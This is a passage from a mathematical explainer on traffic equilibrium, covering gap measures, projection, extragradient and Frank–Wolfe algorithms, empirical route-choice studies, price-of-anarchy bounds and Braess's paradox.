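the total travel cost minus what it would be if everyone paid the current minimal path cost. The sum on the right is the smallest value of c(x) · y over all y in X, so the gap is the largest value of c(x) · (x − y). Setting y = x shows that it is never negative. It is zero exactly when c(x) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for every y in X, which is the variational inequality.

The Wheatstone flow (3/4, 3/4, 0) at demand 3/2, which failed the variational inequality earlier, has a gap of 2.625 − 2.25 = 0.375. This is 14% of total cost, or 1/4 per unit of traffic, which is how much each traveller could save by switching paths while everyone else stayed put.

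The *relative gap* divides the gap by a total to remove its units, but authors use different totals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear regression parallel block coordinate descent method with Barzilai–Borwein steps*, divide by total cost, which gives 14% here. Patil, Ross and Boyles (2021), in *Convergence behavior for traffic assignment characterization metrics*, divide by the minimum, which gives 16.7%. The two values are nearly equal close to equilibrium.

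If the Beckmann function B is convex, its graph lies above its tangents, so

B(x) − B(x∗) ≤ c(x) · (x − x∗) ≤ gap(x).

In the example B exceeds its minimum by 0.0625, well within the bound of 0.375. The gap also limits the error in the flows if costs are strongly monotone with constant α. Since c(x∗) · (x − x∗) ≥ 0 at an equilibrium,

α|x − x∗|² ≤ (c(x) − c(x∗)) · (x − x∗) ≤ gap(x).

Without strong monotonicity, a flow with a tiny gap can be far from equilibrium. If two roads have constant costs of 1 and 1.001 and the single unit of traffic takes the second, the gap is only 0.001, but at equilibrium all the traffic would take the first.

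The relative gap a planner needs depends on which quantities they want to know. In tests by Patil and colleagues on twelve standard networks, total travel time and vehicle-miles stabilized at a relative gap of about 10⁻⁴, link flows at 10⁻⁵, and the most likely path flows at 10⁻⁶.

### The projection method

The existence proof used the map that subtracts the link costs from the flow and returns the nearest feasible flow. The projection method of Dafermos's 1980 paper repeats this map with an adjustable step size γ > 0:

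x⁺ = P(x − γc(x)).

Here x⁺ is the next flow and P is the projection onto X. An equilibrium x∗ stays where it is for every γ, because multiplying all costs by the same number leaves the equilibria unchanged. Projecting two points never moves them further apart, so

|x⁺ − x∗|² ≤ |x − x∗ − γ(c(x) − c(x∗))|².

Expanding the square gives three terms. Strong monotonicity bounds the middle one. For the last, suppose that costs change by at most L times the change in flow, where L is the *Lipschitz constant*. Then

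|x⁺ − x∗|² ≤ (1 − 2γα + γ²L²) · |x − x∗|².

The factor is below 1 if γ < 2α/L². It is smallest at γ = α/L², where it equals 1 − α²/L².

On the two parallel links with costs 1 and 4x₂, the flow alternated between (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) when the step size γ was 1. As long as both links carry traffic, each step multiplies the error in x₂ by 1 − 2γ, so γ = 1/2 reaches the equilibrium (3/4, 1/4) in one step. Among feasible flows α is 2 and L² is 8, so the estimate guarantees convergence only for γ below 1/2, but the method converges for any γ below 1.

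Each projection is itself a traffic assignment problem. The feasible flow y nearest to a point z minimises ½|y − z|², which is, up to a constant, the Beckmann function for link costs yₐ − zₐ. The method therefore replaces one problem with interacting link costs by a series of problems in which each link's cost depends only on its own flow.

Projecting path flows is much easier, because F imposes a separate condition on each OD pair. Within each pair, the projection shifts all entries by the same amount and replaces negative results with zero. But path costs are not strongly monotone if different path flows produce the same link flow, as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) do in the merged Wheatstone network. For these two flows, the inner product of the cost difference and the flow difference is zero while the squared distance is 4, so no positive α satisfies the strong monotonicity inequality.

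The method can still work in path flows if costs are co-coercive with some constant κ. The same expansion then gives

|f⁺ − f∗|² ≤ |f − f∗|² − γ(2κ − γ) · |C(f) − C(f∗)|².

For γ < 2κ the distance never grows. The path costs must approach their equilibrium values, since otherwise the distance would eventually become negative. The estimate does not give a fixed convergence rate for the path flows.

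### Going round in circles

If costs are monotone but neither strongly monotone nor co-coercive, the projection method may fail to converge to an equilibrium. For example, suppose one unit of A-users chooses between a road and a bypass, and one unit of B-users chooses between two links. Let u be the amount of A-users on the road and v the amount of B-users on link 1. The road costs 1 + v, the bypass 3/2, link 1 5/2 − u, and link 2 2.

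A-users want to avoid their road when many B-users are on link 1, while B-users want link 1 when many A-users are on their road. The only equilibrium is u = v = 1/2. The cost map is monotone because the two interactions cancel in the inner product. With p = u − 1/2 and q = v − 1/2, a projection step away from the edges gives

p⁺ = p − (γ/2)q, q⁺ = q + (γ/2)p,

which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + γ²/4. The flow spirals outwards until it meets the edge of the feasible set. A smaller step only slows the spiral.

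The *extragradient method*, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step before the real one:

z = P(x − γc(x)), x⁺ = P(x − γc(z)).

The real step starts from the old flow x but uses the costs at the trial flow z, so it accounts for how the other users will respond. In the example it multiplies the squared distance by 1 − γ²/4 + γ⁴/16, which is below 1 for γ < 2. The two methods give the following results with γ = 1, starting from u = 3/4 and v = 1/2.

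| Step | Projection (u, v) | Distance | Extragradient (u, v) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.750, 0.500) | 0.250 | (0.750, 0.500) | 0.250 |
| 1 | (0.750, 0.625) | 0.280 | (0.688, 0.625) | 0.225 |
| 2 | (0.688, 0.750) | 0.313 | (0.578, 0.688) | 0.203 |
| 3 | (0.563, 0.844) | 0.349 | (0.465, 0.680) | 0.183 |

For any monotone map with Lipschitz constant L, the method satisfies

|x⁺ − x∗|² ≤ |x − x∗|² − (1 − γ²L²) · |x − z|².

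With γ < 1/L, each step brings the flow closer to every equilibrium unless z = x, in which case x is already an equilibrium. Because the costs are monotone, an equilibrium x∗ has a total cost no higher than that of the trial flow z when both are evaluated at the costs of z (the Minty condition), so moving against those costs does not lead away from x∗. Each step requires two projections instead of one.

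Projection steps also suit problems in which no single computer has all the data. In *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017), each agent knows only its own costs and constraints and adjusts its plan by a gradient step, while a central operator broadcasts prices for the shared limits. The paper applies its results to route choice in Oldenburg, Germany, with limits on road access. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central operator with communication between neighbours and tests the method on electric vehicle charging.

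### Frank–Wolfe and its successors

When a Beckmann function exists, an algorithm can simply go downhill on it. The traditional choice is the method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each iteration has three stages:

1. Compute the link costs at the current flow x.
2. Send each OD pair's whole demand along a cheapest path at these costs. Call the resulting flow y.
3. Move from x towards y, to the point where B is lowest on the segment between them.

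The slope of B at x in the direction of y is c(x) · (y − x) = −gap(x), so the second stage gives the gap without extra computation. It also gives the lower bound B(x) − gap(x) on the minimum of B. At the Wheatstone flow (3/4, 3/4, 0), this bound is 2.0625 − 0.375 = 1.6875, the same as the bound obtained earlier from the trial costs of 3/4.

At that flow, y puts everyone on the zigzag path. The repeated linear programmes moved all the way to y and overshot the equilibrium, whereas Frank–Wolfe moves a third of the way and reaches it at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

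The method converges more slowly on larger networks. Its target y puts all the traffic of each OD pair on a single path, so y is always a corner of X. An equilibrium usually divides traffic over several paths, so the flow zigzags towards it in ever smaller steps. Correa and Stier-Moses noted in 2010 that most commercial programs still used the method because it was good enough in practice. A refinement called *conjugate Frank–Wolfe* moves towards a mixture of the new corner and the previous target, chosen to avoid undoing the last step. It finds the exact equilibrium in three iterations in an example in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, though according to the book this is not typical.

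The *method of successive averages* skips the search along the segment and moves 1/n of the way to y at iteration n. It needs no Beckmann function, so modellers often use it as a heuristic for more complicated models, though it is not guaranteed to converge in general.

Patil and colleagues describe the main trade-off as between memory and precision. Link-based methods such as Frank–Wolfe store only link flows but are slow to reach small gaps. Path-based methods store the used paths and shift traffic between them directly. Bush-based methods keep the flow from each origin on a subnetwork without cycles, which makes path flows easy to recover.

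A current path-based solver by Zhang and colleagues updates many OD pairs in parallel and uses a linear regression to predict which pairs will converge slowly and need special treatment. It reduced the relative gap to 10⁻¹² on all five test networks. The largest by number of OD pairs, the Chicago region, has 39,018 links and nearly 2.3 million OD pairs. The regression took about 3.6 seconds there, or 2% of the running time, so the full run took about three minutes.

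They checked their results against a bush-based solver. On the Philadelphia network, the link flows differed by about one vehicle on average, but the link costs differed by only 0.00002. A likely reason is that 9,802 of Philadelphia's roughly 40,000 links have an empty-road time of zero. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the cost of these links is zero at any flow, so their equilibrium flows need not be unique even though their costs are.

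High precision is therefore no longer hard to reach for a single class of users with separable costs. Running time still matters when a planner has to solve thousands of variants of a network, or when users differ. Patil and colleagues report that regional models now commonly include several classes of users and feedback to earlier stages of planning, and that a single run for a large metropolitan area can take several hours. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro, 2026) allows any distribution of the weights that travellers place on tolls relative to time. As with a finite number of classes, the equilibrium minimizes a convex function, but the algorithm must find minimal-cost paths for every weight.

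### Drivers who switch to cheaper routes

An algorithm can find an equilibrium that no real traffic would ever reach. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten already saw the problem in 1956, when they wrote that an unstable equilibrium "would be just an extreme state of rare occurrence". In 1984 Michael Smith gave a model of how drivers might get there, in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*. Drivers on path p switch to each cheaper path q of the same OD pair at the rate

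fₚ · [Cₚ − C_q]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The more drivers there are on the dearer path, and the more they can save, the faster they leave.

The flow is stationary exactly when it is a Wardrop equilibrium. At equilibrium, no driver has a lower-cost path to switch to. At any other flow, some OD pair has a used path whose cost is not minimal. Drivers leave that pair's highest-cost used path and none join it, so the flow is still changing.

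To show that traffic approaches equilibrium, Smith used a method due to Aleksandr Lyapunov: find a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. A suitable one is

V(f) = Σ fₚ · [Cₚ − C_q]₊²,

with the sum over all ordered pairs of paths with the same origin and destination. V is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It changes over time for two reasons:

- Drivers move to cheaper paths. Each driver on path p contributes the sum of [Cₚ − C_q]₊² over all alternatives q, and this sum is smaller on a cheaper path. If costs stayed fixed, V would therefore fall whenever anybody switched.
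- The moves change the costs. This contributes −2 times the inner product of the rate of change of the path flows and the rate of change of the path costs. If costs are monotone, that product is at least zero, so this part cannot raise V.

V therefore falls as long as anyone switches. Since F is compact, the flow converges to the set of equilibria. Smith's theorem also assumes no explicit capacity limits. When a Beckmann function exists, V equals the rate at which switching lowers that function, but the proof works without one.

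The A-users and B-users for whom the projection method spiralled do reach equilibrium in this model. Half the squared distance from equilibrium, (p² + q²)/2, changes at the rate −|p||q|(|p| + |q|), so the flow still circles the equilibrium but moves steadily closer to it. If costs are not monotone, an equilibrium can be unstable. For example, on two roads with costs 1 + x₁ + 3x₂ and 1 + x₂ + 3x₁, the even split is an equilibrium, but even the smallest disturbance makes traffic move away from it.

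A year earlier, Smith (1983) had used the same idea in *The existence and calculation of traffic equilibria* to compute equilibria for networks with interacting junctions. His algorithm steadily reduces a measure of departure from equilibrium to zero if costs are monotone and smooth and a condition at the boundary holds.

### Do real drivers take the quickest route?

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tested whether drivers in Minneapolis–St. Paul take the quickest route. In 2008 they fitted GPS recorders to volunteers' cars for up to 13 weeks and collected 25,157 trips by 143 drivers. They estimated the speed on each road from these recordings and compared each trip with the quickest route between its endpoints.

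Only 34% of trips followed the quickest route exactly. Among commuting trips, which are usually longer, 13.5% did. Zhu and Levinson concluded that the data contradict the assumption that people take the shortest path.

Wardrop's condition requires only that every used route have minimal cost, so drivers can be split among several routes. In the Wheatstone network at demand 3/2, each of the three paths costs 2 and carries a third of the traffic. If an analyst's software picked one of these paths as the quickest, only a third of drivers would be on it, even though the flow is an exact equilibrium.

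Comparing travel times is fairer. About half of the trips in Minneapolis took less than 30 seconds longer than they would have on the quickest route, and almost 90% took less than 5 minutes longer. These delays are still real departures from equilibrium, since the average commute in the area takes 24 minutes.

Some features of the study probably exaggerate them. The speeds are averages over several weeks, so a driver who avoided a jam on a particular day may seem to have taken a slow route. Choosing the lowest of many imprecise estimates also makes the best route look quicker than it was. And a stop of under five minutes, to drop off a child for example, counted as part of the trip.

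Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, used about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers on one weekday in Shenzhen, China. They assigned each trip to its least-cost path at fixed costs, using three definitions of cost, and compared the resulting routes and the traffic at each junction with those of the actual taxi trips.

| Cost used to choose routes | Trips matching exactly | Trips matching to within 10% of length | Fit to junction traffic (R²) |
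|---|---|---|---|
| Time on empty roads | 28% | 37.6% | 0.75 |
| Time the taxis experienced | 28% | 38.2% | 0.89 |
| Experienced time plus delay to others | 18% | 26.3% | 0.60 |

Experienced times predicted the routes of individual trips no better than empty-road times, but they predicted traffic at junctions much better, presumably because many individual deviations cancel out. The equilibrium is therefore more reliable for predicting how busy a junction will be than for predicting which drivers will pass through it. Some of the fit comes from using the same origins and destinations, which is why even empty-road times reach 0.75. Taxi drivers may also know the city better than other drivers.

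Some evidence suggests why drivers deviate from the fastest route. *Analysis of Key Route Attributes for Route Choice Model Estimation*, a Swedish study of about 150,000 GPS trips, found that a route's simplicity mattered more than its travel time. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that only a third of routes minimised travel time, and cited earlier work in which people preferred routes that go south or start out straight. *Deviation between Actual and Shortest Travel Time Paths for Commuters* (2018), a second Twin Cities survey, found more deviation on longer trips and less among older drivers.

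Deviations from equilibrium need not add much travel time. According to *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics found that keeping to habitual routes made journeys up to 7% longer than taking the quickest ones. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) tracked thousands of Singapore students going to school by car, bus or metro, and found that their choices were consistent from day to day and nearly optimal for each student.

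### Equilibrium without perfect drivers

Researchers usually respond to such findings by changing the equilibrium so that drivers can misjudge costs or tolerate small losses. Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, keep Wardrop's equilibrium but explain differently how drivers reach it. In their model, drivers apply the logit rule to a running total of each route's cost, as in the model that leads to the most likely path flows. Most earlier models used an average of past costs.

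In Knight's example, the broad road takes 20 minutes and the narrow one takes 10 + x minutes, where x is the narrow road's flow in hundreds of drivers an hour. With 1,500 drivers an hour in total, 1,000 take the narrow road at equilibrium. Suppose the logit sensitivity θ is 0.1 per minute and the drivers first divide equally. The narrow road takes 17.5 minutes on the first day, 2.5 minutes less than the broad road, so more drivers choose it the next day.

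If drivers average their experience, the process settles with about 820 drivers on the narrow road, which then takes only 18.2 minutes. The travel times cannot become equal, because drivers who saw no average difference would split equally between the roads, and an equal split does not equalize the times. If drivers instead add up the time differences they experience, the narrow road's accumulated lead grows until the two roads take equally long. The lead is then ln 2/0.1, or about 6.9 minutes, which makes drivers choose the narrow road twice as often as the broad one.

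This also answers the economist John Harsanyi's 1973 objection to equilibria of this kind, that when two routes cost the same, nothing obliges travellers to divide between them in the required proportions. In Li and colleagues' model, the proportions come from preferences that travellers formed earlier. Li and colleagues prove that the process converges to a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point, under mild conditions on how sensitive travellers are and how they weigh new experience.

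In the model, traffic can reach equilibrium without drivers knowing every travel time or always choosing the best route. But the model predicts that all used routes cost the same in the long run, so it does not explain why some stay several minutes slower than others. Drivers may count simplicity or scenery as part of the cost, or conditions may change before traffic settles. For example, a major bridge over the Mississippi reopened about three weeks into the Minneapolis recordings.

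## What do unique equilibrium costs imply for efficiency and for changes in demand?

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any feasible flow. It measures how much time drivers lose by choosing their own routes. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, trace this ratio to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, who used the worst equilibrium in their definition because a game may have several with different costs.

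When equilibria are essentially unique, they all have the same total cost Σ dₖλₖ, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is the same for each of them. Otherwise, the ratio may depend on which equilibrium is chosen. In the earlier example with A-users and B-users, every feasible flow is an equilibrium and the total cost ranges from 3 to 4, so the ratio can be anything from 1 to 4/3. In this section costs are separable and nondecreasing, so equilibria are always essentially unique.

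### The 4/3 bound

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that if every link cost is a straight line αₐxₐ + βₐ, with αₐ and βₐ at least zero, the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. Correa and Stier-Moses present a short proof from their earlier work with Schulz. Let x be an equilibrium link flow and y a flow with the lowest total cost. Then

c(x) · x ≤ c(x) · y = c(y) · y + Σₐ (cₐ(xₐ) − cₐ(yₐ)) · yₐ.

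The inequality on the left is the variational inequality, and the proof uses nothing else about equilibrium. It remains to bound the last sum. If yₐ is at least xₐ, the term for link a is at most zero. Otherwise it equals αₐ(xₐ − yₐ)yₐ. Two nonnegative numbers that add up to xₐ have a product of at most xₐ²/4, so the term is at most αₐxₐ²/4, which is no more than a quarter of cₐ(xₐ)xₐ. Adding up over the links gives

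c(x) · x ≤ c(y) · y + ¼ c(x) · x,

and hence c(x) · x ≤ (4/3) c(y) · y.

The Wheatstone network at demand 1 attains the bound. At equilibrium all traffic takes the zigzag path, and the total cost is 2. The best flow divides traffic equally between p1 and p2, and its total cost is 3/2. Each step of the proof holds with equality. All three paths cost 2 at equilibrium, so the best flow also has total cost 2 at those path costs. Links e1 and e4 have zero cost when empty, and the best flow puts half as much traffic on them as the equilibrium does.

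The same argument works for other kinds of cost function, with a different constant in place of 1/4. If costs have the form βₐ + bₐxₐ⁴, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the quantity to bound is y(x⁴ − y⁴). Its maximum is about 0.535x⁵, at y ≈ 0.669x, so the equilibrium costs at most 1/(1 − 0.535), or about 2.15, times the optimum. Two parallel roads with costs 1 and x⁴ and a demand of 1 attain this bound.

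No bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to the lowest total cost holds for all cost functions. If the second road costs xⁿ, everyone takes it at equilibrium, for a total cost of 1. Leaving a few drivers on the first road makes the second much quicker, and the lowest total cost tends to zero as n grows. At n = 100 it is 0.055, so the ratio is about 18. Two roads are enough to produce the worst case. Correa and Stier-Moses stress that it depends on the permitted cost functions and not on the shape of the network.

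### The optimum with twice the traffic

A different comparison works for all nondecreasing costs. The equilibrium never costs more than the best flow for twice the demand. To prove it, let x be an equilibrium for demands d, and let y be any feasible flow for demands 2d. Then y/2 is feasible for d, so the variational inequality gives

2 c(x) · x ≤ c(x) · y.

Costs never fall with traffic, so on each link cₐ(xₐ)yₐ is at most xₐcₐ(xₐ) if yₐ ≤ xₐ, and at most yₐcₐ(yₐ) otherwise. Either way, it is at most the sum of the two. Adding up over the links gives 2 c(x) · x ≤ c(x) · x + c(y) · y, so c(x) · x ≤ c(y) · y.

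In the example with x¹⁰⁰, the equilibrium costs 1 at demand 1 and the best flow costs 1.055 at demand 2, so the bound is almost tight.

The result can also be stated with demand fixed and the roads improved. Suppose each link's cost changes from cₐ(xₐ) to cₐ(xₐ/2)/2. Halving all flows turns an equilibrium of the improved network into an equilibrium of the old one at half the demand, with the same total cost. The total cost when drivers choose their own routes on the improved roads is therefore no higher than the total cost under perfect central control on the old ones.

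### How costs respond to demand

Let V(d) be the minimum of the Beckmann function B when the demands are d. The OD costs are the gradient of V, as noted in the section on the Beckmann function. The proof again uses the variational inequality, this time to compare flows with different demands.

Let f be an equilibrium path flow for d, and g any feasible path flow for other demands d′. No path of pair k costs less than λₖ(d) at f, so C(f) · g ≥ λ(d) · d′, while C(f) · f = λ(d) · d. Since B is convex,

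B(g) ≥ B(f) + C(f) · (g − f) ≥ V(d) + λ(d) · (d′ − d).

Choosing the best g for d′ gives

V(d′) ≥ V(d) + λ(d) · (d′ − d).

At every d, then, a plane with slope λ(d) touches the graph of V and nowhere lies above it, which makes V convex.

Suppose that demand changes slightly, and that the extra travellers of a pair take a minimal-cost path or the missing ones leave a used path. B then changes by λ(d) · (d′ − d), plus an error that is negligible compared with the size of the change. V(d′) is at most the new value of B, and this upper bound together with the lower bound makes λ(d) the gradient of V at d. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion through essential uniqueness. The slope of any plane that touches V from below at d is the vector of OD costs of some equilibrium, and all equilibria have the same OD costs, so there is only one such plane.

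The gradient of a differentiable convex function is continuous, so OD costs cannot jump when demand changes slightly, but path flows can. Cominetti and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Englert and others, who found networks where a tiny increase in demand moves all the traffic to an entirely different set of paths, although no link's load changes by more than the increase.

Exchanging d and d′ in the inequality for V and adding the two versions gives

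(λ(d′) − λ(d)) · (d′ − d) ≥ 0.

If only pair k's demand rises, this product has a single term, so λₖ cannot fall. Hall proved this in 1978 for strictly increasing costs. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini state it for nondecreasing costs and for congestion games in general in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2023).

The inequality does not restrict the costs of the other pairs, which can fall. In an example Fisk published in 1979, links run from a to b, from b to c and directly from a to c. At a flow of x, each of the first two links costs x and the direct link costs 90 + x. Only travellers from a to c have a choice of route.

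| | a to b | a to c | b to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand before | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| OD cost before | 4 | 107 | 103 |
| Demand after | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| OD cost after | 6 | 108 | 102 |

Three more travellers from a to b slow the first link, so one unit of a–c traffic moves from the route through b to the direct link. This lowers the cost for the hundred travellers from b to c. The total cost of all trips falls from 12,444 to 12,384, although more people travel.

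A pair's cost can also fall when every demand doubles. In Fisk's network, the cost from b to c is 24 with demands of 60, 30 and 6, and 18 with demands of 120, 60 and 12. But the average cost per trip cannot fall in this case, because for d′ = 2d the inequality implies that Σ dₖλₖ, with the original demands as weights, does not fall. In the example, this sum rises from 7,884 to 11,988. According to Cominetti and colleagues, Fisk and Pallottino showed in 1981 that such effects could occur in Winnipeg.

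With a single OD pair, the cost of a trip never falls as demand grows, but traffic on an individual link can fall. The crossing link of the Wheatstone network carries D units at demands D up to 1, then 2 − D units, and nothing from demand 2 onwards. A *series-parallel* network is built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Cominetti and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that such a network with one OD pair always has equilibria whose link flows never fall as demand rises. Their 2023 paper extends this to several groups of travellers who each choose one resource from a list, and to games built from such choices in series and in parallel.

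### A road that makes every journey longer

The Wheatstone equilibria found earlier give the OD cost at every demand D:

λ(D) = 2D for D ≤ 1, λ(D) = 2 for 1 ≤ D ≤ 2, and λ(D) = 1 + D/2 for D ≥ 2.

If the crossing e5 is closed, traffic divides equally between p1 and p2, and the OD cost is 1 + D/2 at every demand. The crossing therefore shortens journeys when D is below 2/3 and lengthens everyone's journey when D is between 2/3 and 2. Nobody uses it when D is 2 or more. Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968.

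| Demand | OD cost with crossing | OD cost without | Total at equilibrium, with crossing | Lowest total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 5/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/9 | 5/6 | 16/15 |
| 1 | 2 | 3/2 | 2 | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| 3/2 | 2 | 7/4 | 3 | 21/8 | 8/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 15/2 | 15/2 | 1 |

The price of anarchy is 1 up to demand D = 1/2, rises to 4/3 at D = 1, then falls as 4/(2 + D) to 1 at D = 2. For D between 1 and 2, the optimal flow does not use the crossing, so closing it achieves the optimum without any toll or control.

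V is zero at D = 0 and its slope is the OD cost, so V(D) is the area under the OD-cost curve from 0 to D. Opening a road cannot raise V(D), since it removes no paths. If the road raises the OD cost at some demand, it must therefore lower it at some smaller demand. Verbree and Cherukuri prove, for one OD pair and straight-line costs, that any set of paths that causes the paradox at one demand is strictly beneficial at a lower one. In the Wheatstone network, the reduction in OD cost at demands below 2/3 and the increase above 2/3 have the same area, 1/3.

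That balance ignores how many people travel at each demand. The crossing helps when traffic is light and hurts when there are more travellers. Added up over all demands from 0 to 2, the total travel cost is higher by 1/3 with the crossing than without it. Verbree and Cherukuri define two measures of a set of paths over a range of demands. Removing the paths never makes matters worse on one measure and never makes them better on the other. A planner deciding whether to close such a road therefore needs to know how often each level of demand occurs.

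Deciding whether a given network has the paradox is NP-hard in general, even with straight-line costs, so no known efficient method works for every network. Verbree and Cherukuri give some simple conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for the paradox. For example, if the slope of λ increases at any demand, the network has the paradox at some demand. In the Wheatstone network, the slope of λ is 2, then 0, then 1/2 as demand grows, so the increase at demand 2 shows that the network has the paradox.

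### Where the price of anarchy has kinks

Studies of Boston, London and New York found that the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, rises and falls as traffic grows, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. The Wheatstone network has a simple version of this pattern, with sharp corners at demands 1 and 2, where the set of minimal-cost paths changes. Cominetti and colleagues call such demands *breakpoints*.

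With straight-line costs, the optimum follows directly from the equilibrium. If x is a flow for demands 2d, then

Σₐ (αₐxₐ²/2 + βₐxₐ) = 2 Σₐ (αₐ(xₐ/2)² + βₐ(xₐ/2)).

The left side is the Beckmann function at x, and the right side is twice the total cost of x/2, which is a flow for demands d. Halving an equilibrium for demands 2d therefore gives an optimal flow for demands d, and the lowest total cost at d is V(2d)/2. In the Wheatstone network, the paths used by the optimal flow change at demands 1/2 and 1, half the demands at which the equilibrium paths change.

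This formula gives a second proof of the 4/3 bound. Since V is convex with gradient λ, V(2d) ≥ V(d) + λ(d) · d. With straight-line costs, V(d) is at least half of the equilibrium's total cost λ(d) · d. So V(2d)/2 is at least 3/4 of that total.

Cominetti and colleagues (2019) proved that, with one OD pair and affine costs, the number of breakpoints is finite, although it can grow exponentially with network size. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the price of anarchy either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at a breakpoint, as with the maximum of 4/3 at demand 1.

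The same is not always true of fourth-power costs. D'Ambrosio (2026), in *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing*, adds one link in front of a Wheatstone network and gives every link a cost of the form a + bx⁴. All three paths carry traffic at every demand from 17 to 24, so there is no breakpoint in this range, but the price of anarchy is higher at 21 than at either end. It exceeds 1 by only about 0.0000101 at demand 21 and 0.0000090 at demand 17, so the proof uses exact arithmetic. The example does not suggest that the effect matters on real roads.

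O'Hare and others observed in simulations that, at a breakpoint, the price of anarchy has the larger slope on the side where the equilibrium uses fewer paths. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, prove this for any number of OD pairs if all demands grow in proportion. In the Wheatstone network, the slope is 8/9 just below demand 1, where only the zigzag path carries traffic, and −4/9 just above it, where all three paths do. The slope is −1/4 just below demand 2, where three paths are used, and 0 just above it, where two are.

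Wang and colleagues (2026) let the demands of all OD pairs vary independently and study where the price of anarchy is differentiable as a function of the demand vector d. They assume link costs have continuous derivatives and xₐcₐ(xₐ) is convex. The lowest total cost is the minimum of the Beckmann function for the costs cₐ(xₐ) + xₐc′ₐ(xₐ), so it has a gradient everywhere, by the same argument as for V. A kink in the price of anarchy can therefore come only from the total cost at equilibrium, d · λ(d).

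They show that the price of anarchy is continuously differentiable at any demand vector around which the equilibria can keep using the same set of paths. The demands where it is not differentiable have zero volume in the space of demand vectors. This follows from the classical theorem that convex functions, such as V, have second derivatives almost everywhere. If every link cost is either constant or has a positive slope at every flow, these demands lie on countably many smooth surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space. With straight-line costs, they lie on finitely many flat pieces.

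The set of used paths can change without causing a kink in the OD cost. Wang and colleagues modify the constant costs of the Wheatstone network so that the OD cost is smooth for demands between 0 and 1, even though the set of demands at which the used paths change has positive total length.

They also computed equilibria for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 nodes, 76 links and 528 OD pairs, varying the demands of three pairs and keeping the rest fixed. The kinks form curved sheets in the space of the three demands with the Bureau of Public Roads formula, and flat sheets with straight-line costs. As all demands grew in proportion, they found 247 breakpoints with straight-line costs. Nearly all were genuine kinks, and each was at exactly twice a demand at which the paths used at the optimum change. The computed slopes of V matched the OD costs to within a few parts in a billion.

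The price of anarchy can have a kink even when the travellers whose demand changes keep the same paths. As demand from node 10 to node 16 grew, kinks appeared at demands of about 6,421 and 6,654, although everyone making that trip stayed on the direct link. At the first kink, travellers from node 4 to node 16 stopped using one of their paths, and at the second, travellers from node 10 to node 7 gained a new one.

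The Bureau of Public Roads formula does not quite satisfy the assumption behind the result on surfaces, because its slope is zero on an empty road. The curved sheets in Sioux Falls are therefore evidence that the result holds more widely, rather than an example of the theorem. The results on differentiability and zero volume do cover the formula.

### Systems in which no improvement does harm

Whether Braess's paradox occurs can depend on the costs and the demand, but in some networks it cannot occur whatever these are. Chen and colleagues (2026) characterise all such systems for nonatomic congestion games, where a population's strategies are the sets of resources open to it. An *improvement* lowers some costs, some demands, or both. A system is *immune* if no improvement can raise any population's equilibrium cost, for any continuous nondecreasing costs and any positive demands.

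The Wheatstone network shows what can go wrong. Suppose the crossing costs β instead of zero and all three paths carry traffic. Since p1 and p2 both cost λ, links e1 and e4 each cost λ − 1. The zigzag then costs 2(λ − 1) + β, which must also equal λ, so

λ = 2 − β.

Each reduction in the cost of the crossing raises everyone's cost by the same amount.

The minus sign comes from how the paths overlap. Combining one unit of p1, one unit of p2 and minus one unit of p3, with coefficients that add up to 1, gives loads of 1 on e2, 1 on e3, −1 on e5 and zero on e1 and e4. These loads are also the coefficients of the link costs in the formula for λ. In general, λ is the constant cost of e2 plus that of e3 minus β. Chen and colleagues prove that, when costs are straight lines with positive slopes, the effect of each resource's cost on λ is a weighted average of loads of this kind, with weights that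 depend on the slopes. For a single population, the system is immune exactly when none of these loads is negative for any set of strategies that could all be cheapest at the same time.

They then translate this test into the language of matroids. A matroid records which columns of a matrix are linearly independent. The matrix here has a row for each strategy, a column for each resource and a column of ones. Immunity holds if and only if the matroid is series-parallel for every set of strategies that are exactly the cheapest ones under some positive resource costs. Series-parallel means that the matroid can be built by series and parallel steps, like the networks above.

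For the set of all paths in a network without cycles, this gives Milchtaich's known result that the network itself must be series-parallel. Adding a link from D back to O gives the Wheatstone network six links, one between each pair of its four nodes. This is one of the two patterns that a series-parallel matroid cannot contain.

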